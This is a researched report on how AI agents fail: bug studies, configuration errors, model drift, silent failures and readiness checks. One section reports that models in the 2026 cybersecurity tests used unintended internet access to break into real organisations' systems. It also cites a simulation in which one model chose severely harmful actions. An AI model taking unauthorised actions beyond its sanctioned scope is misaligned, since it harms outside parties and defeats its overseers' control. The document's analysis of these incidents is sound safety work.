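The close agreement is partly coincidence, since the definitions have little in common. Some are also broad, and the five types that Islam and colleagues call unique include references to a module that a library has moved or removed, and computers with too little memory. Counting only parsing and model bugs lowers the shares to about 10% and 3%.

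The share of faults counted as special could also be too low. In a table, a parser that fails on a model's reply looks like any other parser bug, but it may be harder to fix because the same prompt can produce a readable reply the next time. Shah and colleagues don't give separate counts for model output and other input. If all 59 input interpretation faults involved model output, the special share in their sample would rise from 23% to 39%, still a minority.

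Properly testing whether agent bugs differ from those in ordinary software would require classifying both by the same rules. Islam and colleagues come closest, by comparing their results with published figures. API misuse causes 12% to 15% of the agent bugs they studied, which is similar to the 10% reported for deep learning compilers and 17% for open-source C programs. The largest difference is in data format errors, which cause 25% of bugs in deep learning systems but 2.2% in agents. Given the disagreement over schema mismatch, that gap may be due to definitions as much as to the software.

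Roughly a fifth of the recorded bugs involve something that ordinary software lacks, and most of the rest would look familiar to any experienced programmer. Familiar bugs can still have unusual effects in an agent. For example, the streaming fault in agno was a mismatch between two interfaces, and it made agents repeat actions.

### What closed and fixed issues leave out

In all four studies, a bug could enter the sample only if somebody noticed the failure and reported it publicly, and usually only if somebody else reproduced and fixed it. Each of these steps excludes some kinds of bug more often than others.

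Bug reports favour crashes, because users can hardly miss a crash but may never discover that an agent skipped a step. Crashes account for 54% of the bugs that Zhang and colleagues studied and 61% of the Stack Overflow bugs that Islam and colleagues studied. Islam and colleagues found silent failures in only 1.6% of Stack Overflow cases and 5.6% of GitHub cases. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their data exclude silent and unreported failures.

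A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let $s$ be the share of silent failures among the reports, and suppose that a silent failure is $r$ times as likely as a visible one to reach the record. The true share is then

$$\frac{s/r}{s/r + (1 - s)}$$

With $s = 0.056$, this comes to 37% if $r = 0.1$ and 11% if $r = 0.5$. Nobody has measured $r$, so the published shares are very weak evidence of how common silent failures are.

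Shah and colleagues treated bug reports that nobody could reproduce as noise, and Taraghi and colleagues dropped 309 of 3,591 reports because the projects had closed them as stale, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. Excluding such reports is sensible because they often contain too little information to classify, but it probably also removes some of the bugs that are most specific to agents. Models can respond differently to the same input, so faults that depend on an unusual reply are among the hardest to reproduce. Leaving them out would make agent software look more like other software than it is.

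Open-source projects also differ from the agents that companies run. People install a popular framework on many kinds of computer, so its maintainers hear about many incompatible packages. A company may set up its agent once, on one kind of machine. In the sample of Shah and colleagues, 60 of the 352 recorded symptoms were build or installation errors. These are presumably rarer among failures of deployed agents, because they occur before an agent can do anything. A framework bug that affected thousands of agents may also appear in the data only once, so a category's share of bugs can differ from its share of failures.

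Even public discussion may be shrinking as a source of information about bugs. Islam and colleagues found fewer relevant Stack Overflow posts in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023. One explanation they suggest is that developers now take their problems to chatbots, which leaves no public record of the bugs they solve.

Taraghi and colleagues provide a partial check, because they also asked 41 practitioners which faults they had encountered. Faults that were common in the issues tended to be common in practice, with a rank correlation of 0.59, but there were large exceptions. Problems in handling a tool's response made up only 18 of the 419 labels, but two thirds of respondents had encountered them, the highest share for any fault. Failures of the underlying hardware or cloud service had a single label, yet 29% of respondents had experienced one. The survey is small, and its respondents may not be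 typical, since the researchers had more than 10,000 email addresses to recruit from. Still, it is direct evidence that a fault can be almost absent from bug reports but familiar to the people who run the software.

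## Configuration errors

Configuration errors include wrong or missing permissions and credentials, such as the forgotten token in the invoice case. An operator who finds a wrong setting can often correct it without telling the software's developers, so many of these errors leave no public bug report.

Configuration errors are most usefully divided by what was misconfigured, because that usually determines who can correct it. The first four examples in the table come from reports that Shah and colleagues collected. The last two come from *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026), a study of agents that run in containers.

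| What is set wrongly | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and endpoint | Letta, an agent framework, had wrong file paths in its model configuration and couldn't find a template it needed |
| Credentials | GPT Researcher, a research agent, failed because it had no API key |
| Permissions | Browser Use, a tool for browser agents, lacked permission to reach hardware devices |
| Tool and network access | MindsDB had the wrong path to a file that it needed to connect to a database |
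| Resource limits | One project's server had a memory limit of 2 gigabytes, which its developers raised to 4 |
| Deployment platform | A platform gives a server 10 seconds to shut down, but the server may need 180 |

Credential errors are easy to miss before they do damage. Shah and colleagues observe that agents often don't check their credentials thoroughly at startup, so a missing key has no effect until the agent first needs the service that requires it.

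### Telling it apart from a bug, a design flaw or an attack

To identify a configuration error, an investigator has to find out which setting the person responsible intended. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records. If the administrator meant to give it read-only access but ticked the wrong box, the cause is a configuration error. If the administrator ticked the right box but the code ignored it, the cause is a bug. If the company deliberately let the agent delete records but never considered that it might misread a request, the permission is a design flaw. An outsider who tricks the agent into deleting the records exploits the permission, whichever of these three origins it has.

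This test doesn't work when nobody thought about the setting. Docker, a common platform for running containers, gives a program 10 seconds to shut down unless someone specifies another number. If that is too short, the deployment lacks a setting it needs, even though nobody chose a wrong value. This still counts as a configuration error because the class includes missing settings.

Configuration ambiguity, as Shah and colleagues call it, is also hard to classify. An agent may assemble its configuration from environment variables, files, arguments in the code and default values, with no agreed rule for interpreting them. Two components can then read the same value differently. The operator may have set every value as intended, so the fault is arguably in the software's design.

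### Framework and platform make different assumptions

Container platforms treat containers as disposable. They may stop, restart or replace a container with a newer version during normal operation, and according to their documentation, developers should keep anything valuable outside it. Agent frameworks are built on nearly the opposite assumption. The widely used framework LangGraph can carry a conversation across requests, pause a run indefinitely until a person approves the next action, and resume interrupted work from saved state.

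Mastouri and colleagues define an operational contract as a guarantee that a deployment must provide so that an agent still behaves as required when the platform acts on its container. Each contract links a framework requirement, a platform event that can violate it, and an obligation that prevents the violation. For example, LangGraph's production server allows up to 180 seconds for running work to finish after a shutdown request, but Docker kills the program after 10 seconds. The obligation is to set a shutdown period long enough for the work to finish.

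The study covers one framework, LangGraph, and the documentation of three platforms: Docker, Docker Compose (which runs several containers together) and Kubernetes (which manages containers across machines). A language model extracted 45 candidate conflicts, and a script checked its quotations against the documentation. Two of the researchers then judged each candidate, agreeing on 41. They rejected 11 and merged the other 34 into 14 contracts. Four contracts concern saved state, eight concern running work, and two concern clients and external resources.

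What happens to saved state depends on where the agent keeps it.

| Where the state is | After a restart | After a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the running process | Lost | Lost |
| Container's own file system | Kept | Lost |
| Volume (storage outside the container) | Kept | Kept |

Mastouri and colleagues examined 433 open-source agent systems on GitHub that use LangGraph and include instructions for building a container. At least one contract applied to 327 of them (75.5%). Of the 265 systems that needed to keep state between requests, 99 (37.4%) would lose some of it in a restart and 110 (41.5%) in a replacement. Of those 99, 77 had no permanent store, and the other 22 had one but the agent's state never reached it. A restart would also discard the paused run in 23 of the 56 assessable systems that wait for human input.

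A system can save an agent's state and still not resume its work. Of 61 systems that run agents in the background, 54 had no mechanism to resume an interrupted run. The researchers could assess eight deployments of the production server, and all eight kept the 10-second limit. Of 22 systems that create temporary computing environments or other resources that can cost money, 14 could leave them running if the system was killed suddenly.

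These figures come mostly from reading code and settings, so Mastouri and colleagues also ran 12 of the systems and triggered the events. They used only Docker and Compose, so their findings about Kubernetes are based on its documentation and on configuration files. Of the 16 violations they predicted, 14 caused the expected failure. They also predicted that some systems would pass, and all seven of those that gave a usable result did. Both wrong predictions were about one system, whose prebuilt image contained safeguards that were not visible in its repository.

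Mastouri and colleagues call their violation rates lower bounds because they recorded a violation only when they had positive evidence for it. The two wrong predictions show that the rates can also be too high. The researchers chose the 12 systems to cover as many contracts as possible, so 14 correct predictions out of 16 is not an estimate of accuracy across all 433. The rates describe the settings that public projects ship with, which people may change before deployment.

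### An agent that forgets its conversations

Langmanus, one of the 12 systems, keeps its conversations in the memory of the running process. To test it, the researchers loaded conversations from LongMemEval, a benchmark for long-term memory, and then asked questions that depended on earlier turns. They recorded every request to the model and checked whether it included those earlier turns, rather than grading the answers. They checked before restarting the process, after waiting as long as a restart takes, and after restarting it. The second check rules out the possibility that the agent loses the turns after a short delay even without a restart.

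The restart erased the conversations because it ended the process and cleared its memory, as Docker's documentation says it will. When langmanus started again, it had the same code and settings but no record of earlier conversations, so it could not follow a returning user's request to "use the same format as last time".

The usual remedy is to save conversations in permanent storage. The MemCoach project, for example, replaced LangGraph's in-memory store with one that writes to a database file. Conversations survive the replacement of a container only if they are stored outside it. SRE-Agent and tool-kit-ai stored theirs inside, so they kept every tested conversation through a restart but lost them all when the researchers replaced the container. A restart test alone would not have revealed this problem.

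The in-memory store works as documented, and the mistake is to select it for a deployment that needs data to persist. This is in substance a wrong setting, though calling it a configuration error is debatable because developers often choose the store in source code.

### Which repairs held

Mastouri and colleagues also searched public code histories for repairs of such failures and found 122 in 63 repositories. They read the changes to judge whether each repair fully met the obligation, but did not run the repaired systems.

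| What the repair addressed | Repairs | Judged complete |
|---|---|---|
| Saved state | 39 | 32 |
| Finishing work before a shutdown | 13 | 2 |
| Resuming interrupted runs | 23 | 12 |
| Everything else | 47 | 34 |

Repairs to saved state did best because a developer can usually connect permanent storage directly. Shutdown repairs did worst because they need changes in two places. In 11 of the 13, developers changed the program to finish its work after a stop request but did not change the platform's 10-second limit. Among the incomplete repairs for interrupted runs, eight reported the interruption without resuming the work.

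When LangGraph resumes a run, it repeats the interrupted step, so an agent that had already paid an invoice in that step might pay it again. On the two production-server systems that the researchers interrupted, the runs resumed and finished 10 to 221 seconds later, but the server called the model again for the interrupted step. Five projects guarded against duplicate actions by giving each external action a unique key or claim, so that a repeated attempt has no further effect.

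Developers changed only application code in 95 of the 122 repairs (78%), so a study of fixes would probably count most of these failures as bugs.

### Why the counts differ so much

Configuration looks like a minor cause in Shah and colleagues' data. Of 361 root causes, 15 (4.2%) were configuration ambiguity and 5 (1.4%) were credential misconfiguration. However, their filtering excluded user mistakes. The last filtering step removed 6,345 items, which also included feature requests and problems that nobody could reproduce, and the researchers don't say how many were user mistakes.

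The missing number could matter a lot. Scaled up to the 13,602 items that remained, the two categories would account for about 754. If a fraction $m$ of the removed items were configuration errors, their share after putting them back would be

$$\frac{754 + 6345m}{13602 + 6345m}$$

This gives 5.5% if $m$ is zero, about 10% if it is 0.1 and about 17% if it is 0.3.

The figure is higher in incident records from people who run a service. Ranganathan and colleagues classified 156 model-serving incidents, of which about 28 (18%) came from misconfigured deployment templates or from wrong or missing request headers. Those records include operators' mistakes, which the filter on the bug reports was meant to remove. They also cover model serving, where the mix of faults may differ from that in an agent's own code.

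The 37.4% from the container study is the share of relevant systems that contain a particular fault, while the other two figures are shares of recorded faults or incidents. Inspection finds dormant faults as well as active ones. A fault could exist in a third of all systems and still cause few recorded failures if restarts were rare or users didn't complain. Anthropic also found faults by inspection in April 2026, when it examined the simulated tasks on which it trains its models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company flagged over 10% of these tasks for problems that included misconfiguration, but gives no separate figure for wrong settings.

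The inspection figures are more useful than the bug counts to an operator deciding what to check before a launch. A low share of configuration errors among reported bugs is mainly useful to a framework's maintainers, as a measure of how much of their own repair work involves settings.

### The misconfigured evaluations of 2026

The most serious public cases involve tests of hacking ability, in which a developer gives a model a fictional target inside a simulated network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that some test machines mistakenly had live internet access, although the prompt told the models they had none. Anthropic attributed the mismatch to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the test environments.

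As a result, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, including a production database. Anthropic found this in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

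According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, one of the evaluations had a second wrong setting, a fictional company name that matched a real internet domain. Irregular normally checks for such matches but missed this one. It also notes that new domains appear all the time, so a safe name can become unsafe without anyone changing the test. A single check when engineers build the environment would miss that, and Irregular now plans to review its evaluations before each run.

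Meta reported a similar event in early August. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, quote a Meta spokesman who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving Muse Spark 1.1 internet access. The model then breached an outside service that Meta did not name. Irregular confirmed that this was the same test environment issue that Anthropic had disclosed. OpenAI also reported a breach that week and attributed it to a misconfigured test environment.

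Meta's statement attributes the mistake to its contractor, while Anthropic describes a misunderstanding between two companies. If Anthropic is right, closing the connection fixes the immediate fault, but another unstated assumption could cause a fault in the next test. Irregular's plan to document each test's setup and agree on it with customers addresses this problem. The container study found much the same problem in software, where each side had documented its own behaviour but nobody had written down what the combination required.

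The number of errors is also unclear. Irregular says all the public disclosures refer to one underlying issue, which originated in a single evaluation scenario. Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Both could be true if the scenarios shared the same network settings, but neither company explains the discrepancy. At least five incidents might therefore count as a single entry in a catalogue of faults.

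Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it first found signs of internet access. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed them and asked outside testers to adopt several practices:

- Cut off internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- State in the prompt which targets and actions are in scope.
- Phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), because a claim such as "You do not have internet access" may be false.
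- Monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes out of scope.

Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. When it searched its recent internal evaluations, it found other misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a breach of outside systems.

Outsiders have little way to check Irregular's remedies. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes a critic, Woodward, who complained that Irregular's account lacks dates, named owners for the corrective work, and criteria for verifying improvements. Anthropic's list is specific enough for an auditor to test, at least in principle.

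### Whether a wrong setting explains the harm

In July, Anthropic called the events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". There is a good case for this view, because the prompt gave the models false information about their situation, and they could not have reached anyone outside if the connection had been closed. The open connection is therefore a root cause by the usual definition. Closing it also protects outsiders from any model in the test that doesn't break out of its environment, whereas retraining improves only the models that are retrained. Irregular adds that the real site was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken into it, and concludes that the event is weak evidence about any one of them.

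That argument explains how the models could do harm, but not why they did. In its September assessment, Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it now also attributes them to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. It says its July claims about what the models believed were too strong, because it had relied on the models' own statements.

Two pieces of evidence support the revision. In a simulation based on the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The environment was the same, so the difference must come from the models, although Anthropic cautions that simulated results may not carry over to real systems. The UK AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. According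 to Anthropic, the testers had deliberately given it internet access, so the test involved no configuration error in the sense used here.

Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. This low rate is little evidence that a model would avoid harm once it had reached a real system, because the models stayed inside the simulation in the great majority of runs of the scenario with the unlucky name.

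The two answers are compatible if one asks which service failed. Irregular's environment was supposed to isolate the models, and a configuration error fully explains why it didn't. The harm to outside organisations required both the open connection and a model that went ahead and used it, so an investigator should record two faults, each with its own remedy. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor that doesn't represent the organisation's official view, merges the two by attributing the breaches to the models' "malfunction (due to misconfiguration of test environments)". Researchers could later count this event as a model malfunction or as a configuration error, and neither count would show that it needed two repairs.

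## Operational degradation and silent failure

Operational degradation is a decline in a running agent's service over time, with or without a change to its code. An agent that works today can get worse without anyone changing it, much as Irregular's fictional company name could become unsafe. The term doesn't specify a cause, so an investigator who diagnoses degradation still has to find out what changed.

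At least six mechanisms can cause it. The table applies them to the invoice agent, with invented examples.

| Mechanism | Example | Why no error appears |
|---|---|---|
| The provider replaces or retunes the model | The new version reads "1.500" as one and a half | The reply still has the right format |
| Retrieved documents go stale | The agent applies last year's expense policy | The search succeeds |
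| Data access shrinks | After a clean-up of permissions, the agent sees invoices from three offices out of five | The query returns fewer rows |
| Memory accumulates errors | The agent saves one wrong supplier category and copies it into later summaries | Each note is intact |
| Inputs shift | Suppliers start sending scans instead of text files | The agent still extracts something |
| The person responsible leaves | Nobody reads the weekly list of exceptions | The list still goes out |

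When the person responsible leaves, nobody corrects the problems that the other mechanisms cause, though the departure itself doesn't make any particular invoice more likely to go wrong. Dependency drift and faults in the model-serving service, such as Anthropic's three bugs of 2025, can also make a running agent worse.

### Hosted models that change under the same name

Hosted models are the easiest of these to study from outside, because anyone with an account can query one every hour. Some model names are aliases that the provider can point at a newer version. Others include a version number or date, which suggests that the model will stay the same.

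The best-known comparison, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, found large differences between the March and June 2023 versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that these were openly different versions. Answers can also differ when the same version is asked again. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen and colleagues reported that this happened at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Any claim that a model has changed has to allow for this variation.

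Chauvin and colleagues looked for unannounced changes at 189 endpoints, each of which is one model as served by one provider. They used services that report the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour for more than four months. The reported probabilities fluctuate even if the model stays the same, partly because the server processes requests from many customers together. The researchers therefore compared neighbouring 24-hour windows and flagged only jumps far outside the endpoint's usual variation.

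The study found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies serve. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none in a combined 6.9 years of observation. At the average rate they would have had about six, so this is unlikely to be luck, and the risk seems to depend heavily on the provider.

The changes this method detects aren't necessarily declines. It can't distinguish a new model from new software or chips, and one flagged change seems to have been a superficial alteration to how the service converts tokens into text. Two of the providers the researchers contacted declined to give details and two didn't reply. Because the method compares neighbouring days, it suits sudden changes and could easily miss a slow drift.

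*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) detects model changes using prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens are tied, since even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirms one of them, in which the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, an entirely different model. A developer who never read the changelog could easily have missed the change.

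There is less evidence about behaviour. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared ChatGPT-5's behaviour in long conversations in August and October 2025, under the same API name. In August the model showed roughly ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones, and by October the ratio had reversed. The August figures came from the benchmark's original results, so a difference in test set-up could have contributed, but GPT-4o's results were roughly the same in both tests, which makes that less likely. The change was an improvement, but it could still disrupt an agent whose developer had tuned its prompts to the August behaviour.

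*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also recorded drift in Claude Sonnet 4.6 over several weeks, mostly in how much the model reasoned before answering. The evidence for drift in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) is much weaker. Code that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for a database function passed every test one day and failed one test the next, which the paper takes as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. Model output varies from run to run, so a single failure could easily be due to chance.

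An agent can also get worse while its model stays the same. In spring 2026, users complained for about six weeks that Claude Code's quality had dropped. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes and says the API was unaffected. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. Internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. But users noticed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

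On 26 March, Anthropic began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, which made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive", according to the company's account (quoted in Willison, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, 2026). The remaining change restricted the prompt. Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so the reported symptoms varied widely (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, 2026). Hourly queries to the API would not have detected any of these problems.

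### Silent failure and gray failure

Operational degradation and silent failure can occur separately. A tool that times out a little more often each week but logs every timeout is degrading without failing silently. The invoice agent's false report was sudden and raised no error. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 recorded runs of agents built with seven frameworks, on security-focused tasks. These failures occurred within individual runs, so they don't depend on a long decline.

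Cloud computing has a related idea called gray failure. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), which draws on incidents in Microsoft's Azure service, defines it as a state in which at least one user of a system finds it unhealthy while the system's own observer finds it healthy. The user can be a person or another program. For example, a server may have one module that handles requests and another that sends a regular "heartbeat" to show that the server is alive. If the request module gets stuck, the heartbeats continue, so nothing triggers a repair while customers wait.

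| | Users see no problem | At least one user sees a problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer sees no problem** | Healthy, or a fault with no visible effect yet | Gray failure |
| **Observer sees a problem** | Early warning, or a false alarm | Failure that both can see |

Huang and colleagues describe a typical path through this table. A memory leak has no visible effect at first, then slows the service for users while the health checks still pass, and finally crashes the system and sets off the alarm.

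They also show that adding redundant parts can make gray failure worse. If a task makes $m$ requests, each sent at random to one of $n$ parts, the probability that it uses a particular part is

$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^m$$

An agent that makes 50 model calls spread over 10 servers has a 99.5% chance of using any given server. One bad server that keeps passing its health check can therefore affect nearly every run. If that server crashed, the service would send the calls elsewhere.

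This scheme has no separate place for a failure that everyone mistakes for success. If the bookkeeper believes the agent's incorrect report that it posted 14 invoices, neither the user nor the observer sees a problem, so the case falls in the same cell as a system that works correctly.

### Twenty-two postmortems from one agent

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, calls such cases "fail-plausible". The paper studies a personal assistant that Wu designed and runs on a single Mac. The system connects language models to WhatsApp and Discord through OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and has about 40 scheduled jobs, such as a nightly summary of saved notes. By June 2026, it had 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 827 checks that the system follows its own declared rules.

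The study covers the 22 incidents from 9 April to 2 June 2026 that reached the live system, had a period when every automated indicator stayed green, and ended with a full postmortem. Wu sorted them by how the error escaped notice.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment quirk: correct code meets an operating system that behaves unexpectedly | 1 | A watchdog's alarm failed because the Mac's older command shell handled errors differently |
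| Design-assumption mismatch: the code expects a layout or format that the live system doesn't follow | 4 | A function looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and switched to an unfiltered mode |
| Error swallowing and dilution: a layer discards the error or its cause | 5 | An exhausted free quota reached the user as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| Chained hallucination and fabrication: a model turns polluted input into confident false output | 4 | Error messages became a report on an industry crisis |
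| Operational omission and forensic blind spot: someone skips a step, or a diagnostic tool is itself blocked | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody added it to the schedule |

Wu's definition of silent failure includes errors that reach a person without enough information to act on, as well as errors that give no signal. The "Bad Gateway" message therefore counts, although the user did receive an alert.

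The false report of an industry crisis began with one malformed character in text collected from the web. The character cut short a request, which the server rejected with an error. A logging function printed the error to standard output, which the calling program read as data, so the error messages went into the cache meant for the day's findings. Another model call, meant to identify common themes in those findings, wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the user as a routine digest. Wu says the most important fix was one redirection operator, which sent log messages to the separate error stream.

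In another case, the system stored an automatic alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model responded to the alert and gave made-up instructions for changing the computer's privacy settings.

Only two of the four incidents clearly involve a model turning an error or alert into plausible text. In the third, an evening digest announced a software release that had never happened, but its input was a true list of papers with no label to show where they came from, so there was no error to disguise. In the fourth, the model call for a weekly review failed, and an ordinary script, rather than the model, produced a plausible-looking review from leftover headings and recorded that the model had succeeded.

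The failures remained hidden for very different lengths of time.

| Failure | Time |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote notes in a file that the system reserved for control messages, and every reply to the user came out blank | 13 hours |
| The function that couldn't find its file ran unfiltered | 5 days |
| A monitoring script stayed dead because nothing monitored it | 7 days |
| The weekly review consisted of leftover headings | Weeks |
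| 67 of the system's checks ran no code and therefore always passed | Months |
| Backups to an external drive failed | 60 days |

Wu gives the overall range as 13 hours to 60 days, but this is only approximate. The paper also mentions a nine-hour outage, and elsewhere it describes the 60 days of failed backups as an investigation. The operators tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks, so they must have known about the failure for part of that time without knowing its cause. The operating system was blocking both the backups and the diagnostic tools, and the tools' empty output was recorded as normal during the investigation.

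Wu argues that how long a failure goes unnoticed depends on its mechanism rather than on the complexity of the code, because the failures that went unnoticed longest arose between components, where no test ran. This is plausible, but Wu derived the failure classes from the same 22 incidents, so the claim still needs testing on new ones.

A person reading the agent's messages discovered about 70% of the failures. Unit tests caught almost none, partly because failures that tests caught immediately didn't count as silent incidents.

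Wu also examined how well the system's own audit performed on the first 15 incidents. The audit as it stood before each incident would have fully prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check the relevant aspect of the system. The checks added afterwards would wholly or partly block a repeat of 13 of the incidents (87%), which is unsurprising because the operators wrote those checks after seeing what had gone wrong.

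Several of the new checks correspond closely to the incidents:

- A program compares the list of jobs that should run with the computer's actual schedule.
- A scanner searches the code for known differences between operating systems.
- The operators test each new check by deliberately causing the fault it should catch. They found the 67 empty checks when one of these tests failed to set off an alarm.
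- A language model reviews the previous day's messages. It found a fabrication, as well as two bugs in itself.

### What the study of one system can establish

One well-documented case is enough to disprove a general claim. Wu's incidents show that an agent can mislead its user while thousands of tests pass, and the step-by-step account of the false crisis explains how it happened. The postmortems and code are public, so others can check much of this.

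The frequencies, however, come from one computer and one unusually attentive operator over eight weeks, and Wu does not claim that they generalise. In a company whose employees never read the agent's output, people would presumably notice fewer failures. Failures still undetected in June are missing from the data, so the true distribution of durations could have a much longer tail.

The people who run a system know things about it that an outside researcher would struggle to find out, but they are also judging their own work. Wu and Claude classified the incidents without independent annotators, so there is no kappa score for inter-annotator agreement. Claude also helped to build the system and write the postmortems, and it drafted the paper. Their involvement matters most for judgements such as whether a new check would "block" a repeat, and much less for dates and counts.

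### Readiness checks for long-lived agents

Many agents run without an operator watching them. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, describe an agent that legal staff at a large aerospace company built without engineers. When someone asked how anyone would know if it stopped working, and who would receive the alert, nobody could answer.

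Their July 2026 taxonomy has nine classes of failure, each with a readiness check that an organisation can repeat on a schedule or after a change. The examples in the last column of the table are invented.

| Class | Readiness check | Problem it might find |
|---|---|---|
| Model dependency | Is the model available in a supported configuration, and how sensitive is the agent to model changes? | The provider has retired the model |
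| Tool invocation | Do test calls return the right status and fields, and does error handling work? | A tool has renamed a field |
| Retrieval | Can the agent reach its sources, and do typical queries return the expected material? | The search index stopped updating in March |
| Permission and credential | Are the required permissions, tokens and connections still active? | A token has expired |
| Output contract | Does the output have the required fields, format and language, and can the next system use it? | The currency is missing |
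| Workflow and scheduling | Do the steps run in order and on time, when did the last run succeed, and do notifications work? | The Friday job hasn't run for a month |
| Semantic degradation | Do answers to typical prompts still have the expected properties? | Summaries now omit deadlines |
| Ownership | Does the agent have a valid owner, a maintainer and someone to escalate problems to? | The owner has changed teams |
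| Governance | Is the agent in the inventory, with a version history, an audit trail and rules for retirement? | Nobody recorded that the agent exists |

The classes work better as a checklist than as categories for counting failures. An expired token could fall under permissions or tool invocation, and semantic degradation is a symptom that failures in several other classes could cause.

Levy and Berger tested the taxonomy only lightly. They built an auditor as a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions, and gave it six scenarios they had written themselves. Its findings matched the expected ones in all six, including two where the correct response was that the evidence was inconclusive. None of the scenarios covered model dependency, permissions, scheduling or semantic degradation, the class closest to a gradual decline in quality. The researchers call the test an initial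 feasibility assessment and leave validation against independently reported failures to future work.

Wu's incidents suggest roughly how such a validation might turn out. A check on the last successful run should find the job that nobody had scheduled. A permission check might find the blocked backups, but only if it could distinguish a refusal from an empty result. The validation would probably miss the false industry crisis, because the typical prompts would work normally unless a malformed character happened to arrive during the check.

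### The statistics of a slow decline

Suppose that an agent's success rate falls from 95% to 92%. Failures rise by 60%, from 50 to 80 per thousand tasks, but a small sample is unlikely to reveal this. To compare two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of graded runs needed in each period is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

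Here $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and $z_\beta = 0.84$ gives an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a real fall of this size. This gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.0475 + 0.0736)}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}055$$

or about 1,050 runs in each period. A team that grades 20 runs a week would need a year of results before the fall and another year after it. A fall to 85% would take only about 140 runs in each period, or seven weeks.

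Grading mistakes make this harder. If the grader misjudges 5% of successful runs and 5% of failed runs, the measured rates are 90.5% and 87.8%, and the number of runs needed roughly doubles to 2,080.

The choice of baseline matters even more. Suppose the success rate falls from 95% to 92% over 12 weeks, a quarter of a percentage point each week. Detecting the first week's fall by comparison with the week before would take about 122,000 graded runs in each week. A team that compares each week only with the one before will almost certainly miss the decline, so it needs to keep an older baseline.

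More data won't help if the team measures the wrong thing. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. Each standard metric in that study detected at most two of the seven failure modes.

### When the task changes and the agent doesn't

Suppose an agent sorts a shop's customer emails into six queues and gets 95% right. In June the shop starts renting out equipment and adds a seventh queue for rental questions. The agent's model, prompt and code haven't changed, and it would still sort May's emails just as well. But it puts the rental questions in the old queues, so its success rate drops to 92%.

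The agent's service has failed in these cases because the shop now needs seven queues, but no part of the agent is broken. The most plausible fault is the shop's failure to tell whoever maintains the agent about the new queue.

It is harder to find a fault when nobody made a decision. For example, developers might assume that emails will remain mostly text, and customers might gradually start sending photographs instead of describing their problems. The assumption would fit Wu's class of design-assumption mismatches, but it seems better to call it a fault only if the developers had some reason to expect photographs. Otherwise, every agent would contain a dormant fault for each future its developers failed to foresee, and the label would be nearly useless. If the developers had no such reason, a catalogue can record degradation caused by a shift in inputs and leave the field for a faulty component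 empty.

To check whether the agent itself has changed, the shop can run May's emails through it again. If it still sorts about 95% of them correctly, the cause is probably a change in the emails or in what the shop wants done with them. If the score has dropped, the shop should look at the model, the memory and the tools.

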